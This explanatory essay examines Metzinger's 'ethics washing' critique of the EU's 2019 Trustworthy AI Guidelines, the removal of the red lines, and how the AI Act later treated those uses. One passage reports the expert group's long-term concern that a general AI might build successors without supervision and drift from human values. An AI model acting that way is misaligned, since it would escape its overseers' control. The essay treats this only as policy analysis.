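# Thomas Metzinger's "Ethics washing made in Europe" and the EU's 2019 AI ethics guidelines

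## What was the EU expert group, and what was it asked to write?

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger published the op-ed "Ethics washing made in Europe" in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019. It criticized the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), which he had helped write as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, or AI HLEG. Metzinger alleged that the group had set out to define "red lines", uses of AI that are never acceptable, and that members from industry had them removed. He called the result ethics washing, meaning the use of ethical debate or language to look responsible while delaying or avoiding binding rules. Much of the dispute that followed depends on what kind of body the group was and what it had the power to produce.

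### The Commission's strategy and the group's brief

The European Commission is the EU's executive and drafts its laws. On 25 April 2018, at the invitation of the member states' leaders, it presented a strategy called Artificial Intelligence for Europe. Nathalie Smuha, in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes the strategy's three pillars: more investment in AI, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. The expert group was meant to support the whole strategy, including investment, which partly explains why it looked so little like an ethics committee.

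The European Commission began recruiting members in March 2018, before the strategy came out. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* gave the group three jobs: to advise on future AI policy, to steer an online forum called the European AI Alliance, and to propose ethics guidelines on matters such as fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and democracy. In practice, the group had to write two documents. The Guidelines, due first, were for practitioners, meaning the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI. Advice on new binding law belonged in the second document, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, which was for EU institutions and national governments.

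The European Commission did not publicly ask the group to define red lines. They appear neither in the call nor in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), the notice that announced the members. The evidence for such an assignment comes from Metzinger, who told the journalists Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta in *No red lines* that he and a colleague initially had the job of defining non-negotiable values. The published mandate does not rule this out, since a group writing ethics guidelines could decide to include prohibitions.

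The group could not enact laws, because Commission expert groups only give advice. Smuha estimates that there are around 700 such groups. According to the call for applications, the group's documents "will not bind the Commission to any specific follow up".

The Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, selected the members, convened the meetings and supplied the secretariat. Some members sat in a personal capacity and had to act independently and declare their interests. Others represented an interest shared by several organisations, or a single organisation, which could be a company or trade association. Nobody received a fee. Under its *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the group was to adopt its texts by consensus as far as possible. In a vote, a simple majority would decide, and members who voted against or abstained could attach their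 reasons.

Smuha argues that the consensus rule kept any one camp from imposing its views on the rest. That is true, but the rule also gave influence to any camp willing to withhold its agreement, and the charge about the red lines concerns that kind of influence. The rules also made the group's deliberations confidential. Agendas and minutes were to be public, but outsiders depend mostly on what participants later chose to disclose about who pressed whom, and how hard.

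### Who sat in the group

The Commission had planned for up to 30 members. On 14 June 2018 it named 52, from nearly 500 applications.

The best-known figures for the group's make-up come from Klöver and Fanta. They counted 23 members from companies, or 26 (half the group) including lobbying associations. By comparison, they counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Their article does not show how they classified each member, and the official lists do not clearly confirm their numbers.

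The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published for consultation in December (the December draft), has the most useful list of the group's members because it gives their affiliations. Of the 51 people listed, 17 are from companies or investment firms, including Google, IBM, Airbus, SAP and Nokia Bell Labs. Five are from trade associations, and one is an independent AI consultant. The total from industry, including the trade associations, is therefore 22 or 23, depending on whether the consultant is counted, not 26.

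An earlier members page, preserved as a copy in *europa.eu AI* (2018), gives a similar count. By job title, 16 of the original 52 members held company posts and four worked for trade associations. Three more are hard to class: a founding engineer of Skype, a consultant, and a "machine learning expert" whose firm appears only in the later list. The total is therefore between 20 and 23. The count is difficult partly because the membership changed. Between July and December, the representatives of BMW, the telecoms firm Sigfox and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch disappeared from the list, and representatives of Airbus and the consumer body ANEC were added. One member kept the same seat while moving from a company, the bank Santander, to an association, the European Banking Federation.

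The Commission eventually published its own count in Thierry Breton's *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022), which put the final membership at 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, and ten from civil society (six) and public bodies (four). The 23 and the ten match Klöver and Fanta's figures exactly. A plausible guess is that the two journalists used the official categories and then added associations already included in the 23. If so, their ten consumer and civil-rights organisations would also include several public authorities. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a different count, with 26 business representatives out of 56 members. That total is larger than the group's membership at its start or its end, so it presumably includes replacements.

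These differences matter little to the argument about influence. Industry held between 43 and 50 per cent of the seats, according to the December list and the three published counts. It was the largest bloc but did not have a majority.

The figure of four ethicists depends on who counts as an ethicist. When the group was appointed, the philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, listed five members who work in philosophy: Metzinger, Luciano Floridi, Mark Coeckelbergh, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Eric Hilgendorf. There are four without Hilgendorf, who is a professor of criminal law and legal philosophy. But Klöver and Fanta also call another member, Virginia Dignum, an ethicist. Even five or six out of 52 would be few for a body writing ethics guidelines. The Commission answered that the work went well beyond ethics and needed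 companies of different sizes and sectors, but some members did not accept this.

Metzinger was professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz. He worked on the red lines with Urs Bergmann, who led machine-learning research at the online retailer Zalando. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, chaired the group. He also chaired the boards of several companies and sat on the supervisory board of the software firm SAP.

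Ursula Pachl was deputy director general of BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl headed DigitalEurope, a Brussels trade association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. The two shared responsibility for drafting the policy recommendations, and they often disagreed. Bonefeld-Dahl was also co-rapporteur for the Guidelines' assessment list, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019).

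Among the academics, Floridi was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford, and Coeckelbergh held a chair in the philosophy of media and technology at Vienna. Dignum worked on the social side of AI, first at Delft and by December 2018 at Umeå in Sweden. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group from inside the Commission but was not a member. She later wrote about the group in her own name, from the University of Leuven. Her account of the procedure is the fullest published, and in it she defends the procedure she helped to run.

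### Nine months of drafting

The Commission announced the first meeting for 27 June 2018, though Smuha dates it to the 28th. The group then had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it. It split into two working groups, one for the ethics Guidelines and one for the policy recommendations. Klöver and Fanta report that discussion of the recommendations stopped in November 2018 for fear that the Guidelines would be late.

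The draft came out on 18 December 2018. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Officials from the member states gave their views at a meeting in January. Commenters objected that the draft mixed ethics with law, and that at worst this looked like ethics washing. Smuha writes that the group responded by setting up a small legal task force to go through the text and remove that risk. The group therefore knew of the accusation well before Metzinger's op-ed in April.

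The members met nine times in person over the nine months, the last time on 18 and 19 March 2019, and delivered the revised text to the Commission that month. Smuha records that every member signed and that none used the right to file a dissenting opinion, so Metzinger signed too. According to a note on the first page, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the document. The pace drew heavy criticism, including from inside the group. Members had wanted to test the practical part of the Guidelines on real cases before releasing it, but there was no time.

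The ethics guidelines came out on 8 April 2019 and the Policy and Investment Recommendations on 26 June. When Metzinger's op-ed appeared, the public had therefore seen only the guidelines, which were never meant to deal with regulation. The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year, to July 2020.

### What the Guidelines contain

The central idea is trustworthy AI, which has three components. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes such AI as lawful, meaning it respects all applicable laws and regulations, and ethical, meaning it respects ethical principles and values. It is also robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a badly built system can do unintended harm. The December draft had only two components, the first of which combined legal and ethical duties. Separating them was the most visible result of the complaint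 about ethics and law.

The text then moves from the abstract to the concrete in three chapters. The first draws four principles from the fundamental rights in the EU Charter and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it made a particular decision. The December draft had a fifth principle, beneficence, or doing good. Whether to include it was one of the issues that most divided the members.

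The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements for AI systems:

- human oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and supervise the system
- robustness, which covers resistance to attack, accurate and reproducible results, and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong
- privacy, including sound management of data and of who has access to them
- transparency, so that people know they are dealing with an AI system and can get its decisions explained
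- fairness, which means avoiding unfair bias and making systems accessible to people with disabilities
- well-being, which takes in society, the environment and future generations
- accountability, with audits of the system and redress for people it harms

The third is an assessment list of questions for those who build or deploy a system. For instance, the principle of human autonomy leads to the requirement of human oversight. In the AI HLEG's December version of the list, that requirement became questions such as whether a self-learning system has a "stop button" and who in the organisation is responsible for checking that humans stay in charge. Because the group had not been able to test these questions, the Commission agreed to a trial with companies and public bodies, which ran from June to December 2019. A revised list followed in July 2020.

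A closing section gives examples of what AI might do well, and of "critical concerns", the heading under which the contested uses ended up.

The Guidelines are not legally binding. The AI HLEG said so in the December draft, adding that they are not an official Commission document or a substitute for regulation, and it stressed the point further when revising the text. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), released the same day as the Guidelines, the European Commission supported their seven requirements and encouraged companies and others to apply them, which is more support than most expert groups get. A company that disregards the Guidelines faces no penalty for doing so, although it must still follow the laws that already apply to its systems, such as those on data protection.

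## What did Metzinger argue, and how strong are the arguments?

Metzinger's *Ethics washing made in Europe* came out on 8 or 9 April 2019, either the same day as the Guidelines or the day after. Metzinger wrote that the Commission had presented them "on Monday", which was 8 April, and Haggstrom (2019) quoted the op-ed in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on Tuesday 9 April. The newspaper's introduction to the op-ed wrongly says the Guidelines were released on Tuesday. The English page linked to a German version, "Ethik-Waschmaschinen made in Europe", on Tagesspiegel Background, the newspaper's briefing service for decision-makers. The German title is a pun on "Waschmaschinen", the German word for washing machines.

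Later summaries tend to leave out Metzinger's praise for the Guidelines. He opened by calling them good news because Europe had taken the lead in the global debate on AI ethics. He called the text a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on its subject, and said the United States and China had nothing comparable. Haggstrom also quotes him calling the grounding in European fundamental values "excellent" and the first selection of ethical principles "at least acceptable". The praise for the grounding limits what Metzinger can consistently claim in the rest of the op-ed because it is not comparative, whereas the best text in a weak field could still be poor.

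### Can an AI system be trustworthy?

Metzinger's first objection is to the idea of trustworthy AI itself. In the extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls it "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Someone who relies on a laptop battery is disappointed when it fails, but someone let down by a trusted friend can also feel betrayed, because trust involves expecting goodwill or a sense of obligation from the other person. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the resulting argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy.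 They cannot be untrustworthy either, because the word does not apply to them, just as colours do not apply to numbers.

Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, explains why this choice of words might matter in practice. People who think of a system as a moral agent may hold it responsible for harm and overlook those who designed, sold or deployed it.

Zanotti and colleagues reject the conclusion by asking what the concept is for. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. It may perform very well in tests and still do worse on dark skin, or give a diagnosis that nobody can explain or take responsibility for. "Reliable AI", the replacement that several philosophers prefer, would not cover all of these problems. The Guidelines' seven requirements, of which technical robustness is only one, do cover them. Zanotti and colleagues propose a separate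 notion of trust for AI. Like trust between people, it involves reliability and something more, and a person who is vulnerable if things go wrong.

Metzinger could reply that a new notion needs a new word. That complaint is fair but weaker than the charge of nonsense, since people can give a badly chosen term a useful meaning. However, according to *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), "trustworthy AI" has become a common policy goal around the world but still has no widely accepted definition.

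The group's own wording is another problem for Metzinger's argument. In the December draft, the AI HLEG explained that trust in AI includes trust in how people build and use the technology, in the laws and norms that govern it, and in how businesses and public bodies manage it. The duty to respect fundamental rights applied to the development, deployment and use of AI, which are all things people do. The final Guidelines likewise extend trustworthiness to all the people and processes involved in a system throughout its life. This is close to Metzinger's view that trust belongs to people. But the group still included the trustworthiness of the system itself, so his objection applies to that part of the definition.

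He also argued that good, robust AI would make unethical behaviour by an untrustworthy company or government more effective. This is true, but the group's definition allows for it, because the Guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful and ethical as well as robust. If a government used accurate face recognition to persecute a minority, it would be acting neither lawfully nor ethically. But such a government could follow the engineering advice and ignore the rest, and voluntary guidelines could not stop it. Metzinger's point is therefore a better argument for binding law than against the concept of trustworthy AI.

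Metzinger concluded from all this that the talk of trustworthy AI was really about "developing future markets", with ethics debates as decoration for a large investment strategy. Freiman separates this claim about the narrative from his claim that the concept is confused. People can use a confused concept sincerely, so the claim about markets needs its own evidence. The AI HLEG provided some in the December draft, where it openly wrote that it wanted to use ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI" and that user trust would help the technology spread. This shows a commercial purpose, but not that the ethics was only decoration.

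Metzinger later endorsed much the same strategy. In *Geist aus der Flasche*, a 2021 interview with the German higher-education magazine Forschung & Lehre, he said that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point against the United States and China. He called the basic European idea exactly right, but said that the large European companies were not serious about ethics and treated it as marketing.

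### Did the group have too few ethicists?

Metzinger also objected to who had written the text. In April 2019 he told university leaders in Paris that the Guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated", according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). He argued that a group with so few ethicists, between four and six out of 52 members, lacked the competence to produce sound ethics.

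A shortage of experts is a good reason to check a text carefully, but it does not prove that the text is bad. Metzinger criticized the group but called the legal grounding it produced excellent. More ethicists might not have given him the text he wanted, because the ethicists disagreed with one another. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Dignum strongly opposed the section on long-term risks that Metzinger had helped to write.

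His complaints about the content are easier to check. He called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said their rhetoric covered up difficult problems such as explainability. Klöver and Fanta shared much of his criticism but found the text remarkably concrete compared with earlier voluntary codes. They cited, for example, its advice to assess a technology's effects on fundamental rights before developing it.

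Klöver and Fanta were closer to Metzinger on explainability. Under the Guidelines, people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives. The two pointed out that it was unclear how developers could provide one while researchers were still looking for an acceptable method. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at TU Vienna who sat in the group, told them that the work had above all shown the need for more research.

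The word "deliberately" adds a claim about motive, which vague passages cannot prove. Fifty-two people who need to reach consensus will often settle on vague wording even if none of them wanted it.

### What did the group lose with the red lines?

In his charge about the red lines, Metzinger objects to what the group took out. Haggstrom quotes him as saying that the "genuine normative substance" has been "destroyed" in the treatment of long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

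Metzinger argued that ethics guidelines need to rule some things out. Without red lines, a developer can weigh each principle against the others and against the system's advantages. He told Klöver and Fanta that not everything can be negotiable, least of all fundamental rights.

Haggstrom shared Metzinger's disappointment with the final text. But the two had worked together on passages for the Guidelines that the group did not adopt, so Haggstrom was not an independent judge.

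### Does industry use ethics to delay regulation?

Metzinger's op-ed accuses industry of ethics washing, meaning that it "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time", distracting the public and preventing or delaying effective regulation. The term is older than the op-ed, though people often credit Metzinger with it. Wagner (2018) used it in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* and, in a footnote, credited it to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, about two weeks before the Commission named the expert group.

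Wagner had also criticized the Guidelines while they were being planned. The Commission intended to base them on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. Treating the rights as ethical principles risked turning them into "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could enforce in court. Metzinger added the testimony of someone who had helped write the Guidelines.

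Metzinger's accusation combines a claim about intent with a claim about effect. The first is that companies take part in ethical debates in order to delay the law. Good evidence for this would be internal documents, lobbying plans, or testimony from people who heard companies explain their strategy. The second is that these debates delay or weaken binding rules, which could be true even if every company were sincere. Evidence for this would need to show that lawmakers held back because of the ethics work.

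The main evidence of intent is Metzinger's own account. He told Forschung & Lehre that companies wanted only voluntary commitments, staged pseudo-debates to buy time, and openly threatened to leave Europe if it began to regulate. He did not say which companies had made the threats. If his account is accurate, they opposed regulation, but a company that openly threatens to leave does not need an ethics debate to hide its opposition. Metzinger accepted that industry had a good argument here, because high standards could drive investors and researchers to countries with lower ones.

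The evidence for an effect is somewhat better. In November 2018 the group paused work on its policy recommendations, and Klöver and Fanta observed that this suited DigitalEurope and its member companies, because it gave them more time before any binding rules. But the two journalists attributed the pause to the tight schedule rather than to industry pressure, and the group was postponing advice about laws, not a law. The EU eventually passed the AI Act, so the ethics work did not prevent regulation, though it is hard to know whether it delayed the Act.

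The December draft also counts somewhat against Metzinger. In it, the AI HLEG wrote that the Guidelines were neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it, so it is hard to argue that the group as a whole presented them as an alternative to law. But this is not evidence of what individual companies hoped for, and it could not stop politicians from using the Guidelines as a reason to wait. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, too, sometimes used ethics as a substitute for regulation. The group also wrote in the draft that existing EU law already applied to AI, which opponents of new laws could quote.

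Motives are so hard to prove that it may be better to judge ethics initiatives in other ways. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, defines ethics-washing partly by its purpose, but recommends looking at who defines the ethics and what effects it has. Wagner offers a more detailed test, according to which a serious ethical framework needs:

- early and regular participation by outsiders
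- independent external oversight
- openness about how and why its authors made their decisions
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- a guarantee that ethics will not replace fundamental or human rights
- a clear account of how its commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when they conflict

The Guidelines handle their relationship with law fairly well, especially after the group separated "lawful" from "ethical". The public consultation gave outsiders a say, but only after a draft existed. The Guidelines do badly on openness, because the group's deliberations were confidential, and on oversight, because no outside body checks whether companies that adopt them follow them.

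Metzinger saw the same pattern in ethics work that companies funded. In his Paris speech, at the annual conference of the European University Association, he attacked the Technical University of Munich for accepting $7.5 million from Facebook to found an AI ethics centre. He said that nobody believed Facebook was sincere and that the university had damaged its reputation. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, told Times Higher Education that the centre had no obligation to Facebook and that outcomes mattered more than a company's motives. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of insincerity, but helping Facebook delay regulation would also be an outcome, and the donation alone does not show whether the centre did that.

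Google provided another example on 26 March 2019, when it announced an outside council to advise on the ethics of its AI work. It dissolved the council nine days later after protests about the membership. Floridi had been willing to serve on it. The episode shows how close some ethicists were to the companies, but the council was too short-lived to have delayed much regulation.

### What did Metzinger want instead?

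Metzinger wanted universities and civil society to "recapture the process" from industry. He thought only the new European Commission, due to start work after the summer of 2019, could realistically draw convincing red lines. In his view, the United States under Donald Trump had lost its moral credibility, and China was too advanced in mass surveillance to be a source of serious ethics. He believed the chance to influence the future of AI would be gone within a few years.

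In Paris he also proposed that the EU spend an eighth of its AI research budget on studying AI's ethical implications. He later told Forschung & Lehre that he had called for a professorship in the applied ethics of AI at every European university. Metzinger represented the European University Association in the expert group and, by his account, spoke for 800 universities. His proposals may have been good, but they would have brought money and influence to the institutions he represented, so they deserve the same scrutiny he gave to industry's proposals.

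Keeping companies out of the universities' work would also be hard. Magnus Rattray, who directed the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, agreed with Metzinger at the conference and said technology companies should pay tax and let governments fund ethics centres. But Rattray was involved with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, which took money from industry. He said such an institute could hardly avoid working with business, because companies hold so much data.

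Moving the debate to universities would not in itself prevent delay, since politicians can wait for professors to finish a debate, just as they can for companies. To prevent delay, Metzinger needed the new Commission to act, and he told Klöver and Fanta that the rules had to be binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate. The Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020. Two months later, in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, he and Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

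## What happened to the red lines, in the Guidelines and in later EU law?

Metzinger and Bergmann held several workshops on the red lines. According to Klöver and Fanta, the uses they wanted to rule out included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. In his op-ed, Metzinger gives a slightly different list: lethal autonomous weapon systems (weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control), state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

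### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The earliest known wording of the red lines comes from a draft that leaked before the group published anything. The law firm Freshfields, which had taken part in workshops during the drafting, reported that this draft listed uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory" under the heading "Red Lines for the application of AI". In the December draft, the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI". The AI HLEG noted there that its members had not agreed how far the listed uses raised concerns, and asked the public for its views.

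The group therefore dropped the heading before 18 December 2018 and before the public consultation. Articles from April 2019, including Klöver and Fanta's, can give the impression that the red lines disappeared only in the final version.

In the December draft, the AI HLEG also called for a balance between what should and what can be done with AI, and warned that it might later shorten the list. In the final text, the group moved the list from the first chapter, where it directly followed the ethical principles, to the end of the third, as Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* shows.

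Freshfields quoted only a few words of the leaked section, so a closer comparison has to start with the December draft. The wording weakened in some places and strengthened in others between December and April.

The December draft discussed identification under the heading "Identification without Consent". The default assumption was that people had not consented, unless existing law or the protection of core values clearly justified the technology. The AI HLEG observed that internet users agree to things without thinking, and wanted new ways for people to give verified consent. It accepted identification for purposes such as detecting fraud or terrorist financing. The final text drops the default assumption and the words "without Consent" from the heading. But it requires a clear basis in existing law, whereas the draft also allowed justification by "core values", which could have covered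 a good deal.

The passage on covert AI lost some force. In the December version, a human "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. In April, "has to" became "should". The group also cut a warning that people who control AI might otherwise manipulate others on an unprecedented scale. Both versions let developers either tell people about the AI or let them ask, which leaves a loophole because people who don't suspect they are dealing with an AI will not ask.

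The clearest loss is a sentence from the section on citizens' rights, where the AI HLEG had written in December that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". This was effectively a red line, though it wasn't called one, and it is missing from the final text. The separate passage on scoring among the critical concerns became stricter, however. In December it dealt with public authorities that rate people's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" on a large scale. In the final version, the AI HLEG added private companies, required a clear justification for any scoring, and said people should be able to challenge their scores if they cannot opt out. But in the passage's heading, the group objected only to scoring that violates fundamental rights, which EU law already protected.

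Both published texts, the December 2018 draft and the final Guidelines, kept a passage on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In the draft, the AI HLEG warned of an uncontrollable arms race and supported the European Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018, but also noted that LAWS can reduce collateral damage, for example by "saving selectively children". The final text is tougher on LAWS because it keeps the warning and the support for the resolution but drops the sentence about collateral damage.

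Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported that Parliament wanted a common EU position and a binding international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems. By endorsing the resolution, the group supported a ban as a goal for governments, but it did not tell the developers who were supposed to use the Guidelines to stop building such weapons.

The final Guidelines do contain some non-negotiable ethical principles, although Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that none remained. Smuha quotes a passage that the group added after the consultation, under which certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". But the passage does not name any use of AI, so a company has to decide for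 itself whether its product is ruled out. A list of red lines would have settled some of those cases in advance.

### Who asked for the change?

The accounts of who wanted the red lines removed come from two members of the group. Metzinger blamed numerous industry representatives. In the op-ed, he added that the chair, Ala-Pietilä, had first asked him to take out the phrase "non-negotiable", and that some of the members who then insisted on removing "red lines" wanted a "positive vision". Those members did not necessarily work for industry. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

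Pachl represented consumers and was already at odds with Bonefeld-Dahl over the policy recommendations, so she was not a neutral witness. But her account agrees with Metzinger's, and both spoke on the record about a process they had taken part in.

It is less clear why the other members gave way. Industry members did not have a majority, so they could not have won a vote alone. Either some members from outside industry also disliked the red lines, or they gave them up for the sake of consensus. Industry was not united either, since Bergmann, who worked for Zalando, had helped write the red lines.

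Metzinger also wrote that the group had deleted three red lines completely and watered down the rest, but he did not list the three. Of the uses in his op-ed, only AI beyond human understanding and control has no entry of its own in the December draft, though part of that idea appears there as a long-term risk.

### The long-term risks

The December draft has a subsection that gives three examples of long-term concerns. The first is artificial consciousness, or AI with subjective experience. The AI HLEG wrote that such AI could create large amounts of suffering, and that people might have to grant it rights. The second is artificial moral agents, which form moral judgements and act on them, and might make it harder to hold humans responsible. The third is a general AI that builds more powerful successors without supervision. It might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers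 had carefully built those values in.

The group thought such scenarios might be very unlikely, but argued that the possible harm justified spending money to reduce the uncertainty. It also warned that the subsection was "highly controversial" among its members.

Only a short, general paragraph on long-term concerns remains in the final text. The examples are in a footnote, with a remark that many people consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Both were academics, so industry pressure alone cannot explain this cut.

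Smuha describes a similar division. Members argued about general AI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of the last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved attention, but they disagreed about whether these two were real examples of such risks. The public comments were just as divided. Smuha writes that the camps on the most controversial points often did not line up with industry, academia and civil society. Her examples are general AI and the principle of beneficence. She does not mention the red lines, so her observation does little to refute Metzinger's account of how they disappeared.

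The group also wanted to handle the long-term risks differently from the red lines. In the December draft, it proposed monitoring and studying these risks, with no ban on research into them.

### The same group calls for a ban

Some of the prohibitions reappeared in June 2019 in the group's Policy and Investment Recommendations. The group called for a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals. It wanted governments to commit to not carrying out mass surveillance, and it wanted the EU to restrict the development of automated lethal weapons. It also proposed a duty to disclose that a system is not human whenever people might think it is.

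Smuha adds that the group wanted the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns listed in the Guidelines. For systems that significantly affect people's lives, it suggested considering mandatory traceability, audits and oversight before use.

This counts against the simplest version of Metzinger's charge, because much the same group, with a large industry bloc and with Bonefeld-Dahl sharing responsibility for the drafting, accepted a ban in a document for lawmakers. Perhaps members kept prohibitions out of the voluntary code because they thought prohibitions belonged in law. The criticism in April may also have made a second refusal embarrassing. The published texts are compatible with either explanation.

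The Commission was more cautious in its White Paper of February 2020, which proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI but no outright bans. A draft leaked in January had mentioned a ban of three to five years on face recognition in public places. In the published version, the Commission instead promised a public debate about when such use might be justified. The White Paper did not cover military AI.

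### What the AI Act prohibits

The Commission first proposed bans in April 2021, in its draft of the AI Act. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices, has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list originally had eight bans, two of which closely match Metzinger and Bergmann's proposals.

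The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. For example, a city that used people's parking fines to refuse them housing could break the rule, but a bank that judges loan applicants by their financial history normally would not. The Commission's original proposal covered only public authorities, but the final law also covers companies. It therefore applies to more organisations than the "never" in the December draft, which concerned governments, but prohibits fewer kinds of scoring.

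The ban on face recognition has larger gaps. It concerns the police and other law enforcement bodies, which may not identify people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible places. There are three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes

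National law must permit the use, and the police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act classes identifying people later from recorded video as high-risk and permits it under conditions.

Under other parts of Article 5, nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools also may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. In the December draft, the AI HLEG had mentioned lie detection and personality assessment from tiny facial expressions, which raise similar problems.

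Covert AI is not on the AI Act's list of bans, but Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious or the law authorises the system for fighting crime. This is stricter than the Guidelines, because people no longer have to ask. The transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

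The Act does not cover AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's legislators reasoned that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is better suited to regulating military AI. Metzinger had thought lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) obviously belonged on the list of red lines, but the Act has less effect on them than on any other proposed red line.

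Governments have discussed LAWS at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before a 2026 review conference. The group works by consensus, so a few military powers can hold up the talks, and there is still no binding treaty.

The Act also deals with some of the long-term concerns, though it has no rules on artificial consciousness. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the Act's preamble, these risks include the difficulty of keeping models under control and aligned with human intent.

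### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. When negotiations broke off without agreement on 28 April 2026, two new bans were among the five issues still open, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. According to the law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council adopted it on 29 June and the law entered into force on 27 July.

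The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the existing bans in Article 5 and added two, bringing the total to ten, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One new ban concerns AI that generates or alters realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

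Neither practice appears in the lists published by Metzinger and by Klöver and Fanta. The European Union banned them because "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, had spread widely. Under the bans, a provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly does so without reasonable safeguards. An organisation or professional that uses AI breaks the bans only by using a system for that purpose. There are exceptions, for instance for authorities investigating crimes. The workshop lists would have needed similar detail before a court could apply them.

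The delays affect two of the original red lines. The European Union postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as biometrics, education and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date covers police searches of recorded video and many kinds of scoring that remain legal. Until then, the main limits on these uses come from other laws, especially data protection law.

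The table compares the proposed red lines with the Guidelines and with EU law in December 2026.

| Proposed red line | Guidelines, April 2019 | EU law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Critical concern, with support for Parliament's call for a ban | No ban; the AI Act excludes military AI |
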